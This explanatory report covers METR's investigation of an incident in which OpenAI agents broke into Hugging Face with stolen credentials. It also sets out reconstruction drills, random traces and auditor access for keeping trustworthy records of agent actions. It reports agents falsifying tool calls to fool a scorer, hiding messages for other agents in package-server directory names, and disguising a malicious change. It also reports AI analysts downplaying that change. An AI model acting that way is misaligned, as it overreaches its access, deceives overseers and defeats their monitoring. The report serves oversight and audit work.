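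METR searched its transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages. It found some, but none that succeeded, and it thinks changes to the board are unlikely to have affected its findings. Agents had little reason to delete messages that helped them cheat. But METR had no transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so it couldn't check the days when tampering would have been easiest.

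On 13 July, 19 agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys, which gives those messages some protection against tampering. METR found 429 valid signatures from that day. But signed messages make up less than 1% of the total, and a signature can't reveal that someone deleted the whole message.

### An unavailable model and unreliable analysts

METR couldn't re-run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its files after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out replays like those AISI ran with Mythos 5. METR could read the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, but couldn't test whether they would have stopped if the facts had been different.

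The volume of material was another problem. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, at an estimated cost of $400,000. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, which the researchers could only partly check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

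The analysts also tended to excuse the agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

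GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the AI analysts were reviewing what other copies of the same model had done. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have detected them. Without AI analysts, three people could not have covered this material in six days.

### Falsified tool calls

METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. These transcripts list commands that the system didn't run, or results that the commands didn't produce. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the main board.

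The agents wanted to fool the test's scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. All the falsified calls METR found were small, easily recognised experiments, such as a harmless command that returned a made-up word. The transcripts also showed the agents' preparations, and METR found no agent that had managed to remove earlier entries from its transcript.

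METR can't rule out more skilful falsification, which might leave no visible trace. It argues that agents would probably have moved gradually from small tests to ambitious ones, and that it would have seen some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same transcripts and AI analysts.

OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the transcripts OpenAI gave METR contained false results. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after it was stored. METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR received, which counts against the first explanation. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking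 the report's claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

To resolve this problem, OpenAI would need to compare the 96 transcripts with a record of which commands actually ran, taken from a system the agents couldn't reach. Tamper-evident logging would not have solved it, because the results were already false when they entered the log.

### Which findings have independent support

| Finding | Evidence | Independent support |
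|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's server logs, logs from the outside sandbox, OpenAI's records, public links | Strong, because several organisations held the records |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Strong, because both companies had records of them |
| The agents accessed only five customer datasets | Hugging Face's investigation | None, and it depends on how complete the logs were |
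| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts and message board | None outside OpenAI's data, which AI analysts classified |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Reasoning text | None outside OpenAI's data |
| Agents didn't alter the message board | No successful attempt in METR's transcripts | None, and the transcripts don't cover the riskiest days |
| Falsified tool calls didn't affect the logs that OpenAI's monitors see | OpenAI's statement | None |
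| On-call staff advised against stopping the June run | OpenAI's account | None, although it is an admission against OpenAI's interest |

METR's and OpenAI's reports often agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the reports are not independent. For example, METR estimates that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's timeline has 09:41. Both times come from OpenAI's data, so an error in that data could appear in both reports. OpenAI's report also drew partly on METR's work, and METR took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

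OpenAI probably has the records to answer some of the questions that remain open. One is why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment at around 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but it doesn't know what. A log of the jobs that OpenAI's systems started and stopped that night could show whether a person, an automatic limit or a fault was responsible.

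## Testing whether the trail is good enough

Several weeks after the break-in, METR traced a random sample of messages and learned how incomplete its first transcripts were. A company can run this kind of test before anything goes wrong, while it can still add a missing log. The most thorough version is a reconstruction drill, in which a few people stage harmless events and others try to work out what happened using only the records.

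### Running a drill

At the invoice company, the finance manager and a member of the security team plan the drill. Over two weeks they stage 20 events based on the company's materiality table.

| Staged event | Number | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment after a lost reply | 4 | One euro each, to an account the company owns |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | 3 | The supplier is invented |
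| File sent outside the company | 3 | Made-up data, to a mailbox the company owns |
| Refused payment followed by smaller ones | 3 | A few euros, to the company's own account |
| New credential for the agent | 2 | It gives access to nothing |
| Message between agents outside approved channels | 2 | The text has no effect on any task |
| Invoice unpaid after its due date | 2 | The supplier is invented |
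| Alert switched off for a minute | 1 | A second alert covers the same events |

The events have to pass through the live agents, harness and payment service. Adding made-up entries to a copy of the log, as in the test of an AI analyst, shows whether someone can find a record, but not whether the company's systems would have created it.

Before the first staged event, the planners write down the time, agent, authority and effect of each one. They give the company's outside auditor a hash of this list so that nobody can change the answers later. One planner stays reachable throughout, because a staged event may set off an alert. The security team treats every alert as real until that planner confirms it is part of the drill. Otherwise, staff might ignore a real attack during those two weeks.

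The investigators then receive the records and must list every material event and establish which agent acted, on whose authority and with what effect. The planners don't tell them how many events were staged, because investigators who knew there were 20 might stop looking once they had found that many. The planners separately note which events triggered an alert, so that the drill measures detection as well as reconstruction.

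### Scoring the results

Suppose the investigators report 24 events.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events found | Staged events on the investigators' list, out of all staged events | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right agent and authority | Staged events with both correct, out of all staged events | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Effect confirmed | Staged events whose effect they checked in a system of record, out of all staged events | 13 of 20 (65%) |
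| False findings | Wrong findings, out of all findings | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Time taken | Median working time for each staged event found | 50 minutes |

The first three measures divide by 20. If the second divided by the number of events found, a team that found only two events and attributed both correctly would score 100%.

A finding that isn't on the planners' list may still be right. Here the investigators reported six such events, and the planners checked each one before counting it as false. Two were real events that nobody had noticed.

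With only 20 events, a result of 90% is imprecise. If the true rate is *p*, the share found in a drill of 20 will fall within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20)

of *p* about 95% of the time. The 95% interval contains every value of *p* for which 0.90 is within that distance. At *p* = 0.70 the distance is 0.20, which just reaches 0.90, and at *p* = 0.97 it is about 0.07, which also just reaches it. The interval therefore runs from about 70% to 97%. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 84%, or about one event in six missed.

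Small drills also measure progress poorly. If the company found 14 of 20 events in spring and 18 of 20 in autumn, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the trail hadn't improved. Finding 90 of 100 events would narrow the interval to between 83% and 94%. The company could reach 100 by combining five drills, as long as it hadn't changed its logging in between.

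Which events the investigators missed matters more than the overall rate. In this drill, they missed two messages sent between agents outside approved channels, which were the only events of that type. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough reason to look at how the company records such messages.

A planner who knows the answers should then search the records for each missed event. If the record exists, the investigators overlooked it and need better search tools or more time. If it doesn't, the company has to add a recording point. METR could trace only three of 15 messages in its first transcripts, but OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and traced six, so METR's search had missed the records for at least three messages.

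### What staged events can't show

The planners can stage only events they have thought of, and a company has probably already set up logs for those. Few planners before July 2026 would have staged an agent that left messages for other agents in the directory names of a package server, as OpenAI's agents did. A high score in a drill is evidence about familiar kinds of events, and the interval of 70% to 97% doesn't cover the uncertainty about unfamiliar ones.

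Tests based on past incidents have the same weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall, the share of such behaviour that the monitor catches. This should help if agents do something similar again, but a good result on the July transcripts is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

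Staged events are also easier to trace because nobody is trying to conceal them. The planners could make some harder to reconstruct by having an agent report a false result or by staging an event while the record store is down. They could also ask an outsider to design part of the drill, or borrow events from other companies' incident reports. The drill would still include only events that somebody thought of, so the company also needs checks that start from events nobody chose.

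### Routine checks between drills

The simplest routine check is to compare counts from independent sources every day. The company already does this for payments. It can do the same for emails, using the mail server's count, and for new credentials, using the identity service's count. Here too, a program should match individual items as well as totals wherever the two sources share an identifier.

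A program should recalculate the hash chain once a week and compare the result with the witness's latest checkpoint. Someone should occasionally test the program by changing one digit in a copy of the log and running the program on that copy. If it still reports that the chain is valid, its earlier reports can't be trusted.

Restoring old records takes more effort, but a backup that nobody has opened may be useless, and problems are easier to fix before an investigator needs the records. Every quarter, the company could pick a random day from the past 18 months, restore that day's records from the second site and try to rebuild the history of one invoice. The files may be intact but the encryption key lost, or the current software may not recognise an old field name. The restored log may contain only hashes, because the backup left out the separate store that held the emails and account numbers.

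The most informative check is to pick a random effect the agent had outside the company and trace it back to a person. For example, a reviewer picks a random debit from the bank's ledger, finds the payment number, and follows it to the attempt, the intent and the manager who approved it. Like an investigation, the check has to start with the effect, because starting from the log would miss any payment the log omits.

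METR used the same approach when it traced 100 random messages, and the invoice company could do it continuously on a smaller scale. Tracing ten random debits a week, at ten minutes each, takes less than two hours. If all 520 debits sampled in a year lead back to an approval, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of its payments are untraceable. The company should sample emails and file transfers separately, because their records may be much weaker than those for payments.

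### What an auditor should ask for

A company that demonstrates its dashboard to an auditor chooses the page, the dates and usually an example that works. The auditor learns that the dashboard can display an event, but not how many events never reach it. An auditor should ask for these things instead:

- a list of every agent in use, including test systems, and the records that cover each one
- a bank statement that comes directly from the bank, from which the auditor picks the payments to trace
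- the raw events behind one past dashboard figure, so that the auditor can recalculate it
- the names of everyone who can change or delete logs, and a record of each time someone did
- a checkpoint obtained from the witness, to compare with the company's log using the auditor's own software
- the results of past drills, including failures, and every difference that is still unexplained

The list of agents is the most important item, because an auditor can't sample from a system nobody mentioned. Similarly, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't establish whether an AI developer's monitors cover every place it runs the model, or how the developer responds to a warning.

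An auditor should be suspicious of a company that reports no failures. A trail that covers 10,000 calls a day will have some lost records and some differences that took days to explain, so a company that has found none probably hasn't checked for them.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

An auditor also needs enough access to run these tests and enough freedom to publish the results. METR had better terms with OpenAI in August 2026 than in June. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In August, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but it agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR could also tell readers if any important redactions remained unexplained, and it reported none. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the model access it needed for its analysis.

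OpenAI kept considerable control. It chose the dates, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions that did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

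According to The Decoder, METR had said that outside investigators need to be able to do things like run the models involved and search their training data. METR interviewed nine researchers and eventually received nearly complete transcripts, but it couldn't run the main model, and its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Critics objected that such a report isn't independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite METR next time. They also thought the scope was far too narrow, since agents had misbehaved before those dates and broke into OpenAI's own systems after them. Some wanted a neutral body with powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

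METR had already addressed part of this in the report. It wrote that its staff knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. Its frank admission supports the critics' main point, because readers cannot see what those judgement calls changed.

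The count from a random sample leaves less room for such judgement, and in this case it also led to METR receiving more data. In early August, METR asked for a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones because assembling the rest would take a long time. OpenAI supplied the larger set after METR's trace exposed the gaps, and METR learned only then that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. METR might have published its report without that finding if it had not run the completeness test.

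### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since let evaluators work inside their offices for longer periods. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

Narrow redactions can still remove most of the most informative evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.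 Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a dispute procedure. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

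Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of their pilot. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their controls during training, evaluation and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI calls his account a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo has the right to explain such limits publicly, so at least readers won't mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one.

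### Which arrangements require a test of the records

METR's August investigation tested how complete OpenAI's records were. None of the investigation's seven questions required this test, but METR chose to do it and OpenAI cooperated. Anthropic's arrangement with METR may give enough access for a similar test, but the arrangement's stated purpose is to assess risk.

OpenAI's pilots have other aims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo's plan comes closer to testing the trail because it includes assessing whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. That would test one kind of evidence, but not whether the records of agents' actions are complete.

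Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But these audits may not have to test action records. An auditor could compare a developer's written policies with what its staff describe, and not trace any actions. Whether auditors do more will depend on the scope and standards they work to.

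Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. By Anthropic's account, they pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, but this description doesn't specify what those outsiders will examine. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If reviews like Transluce's are enough, a company can keep its pledge without anyone testing its action records. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require drills and random traces.

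The invoice company doesn't develop frontier models, so it would have to put such a test in its own auditor's contract. The contract could require the auditor to pick 60 debits at random from a statement the bank supplies, trace each to the person who approved it, and report how many it couldn't trace.
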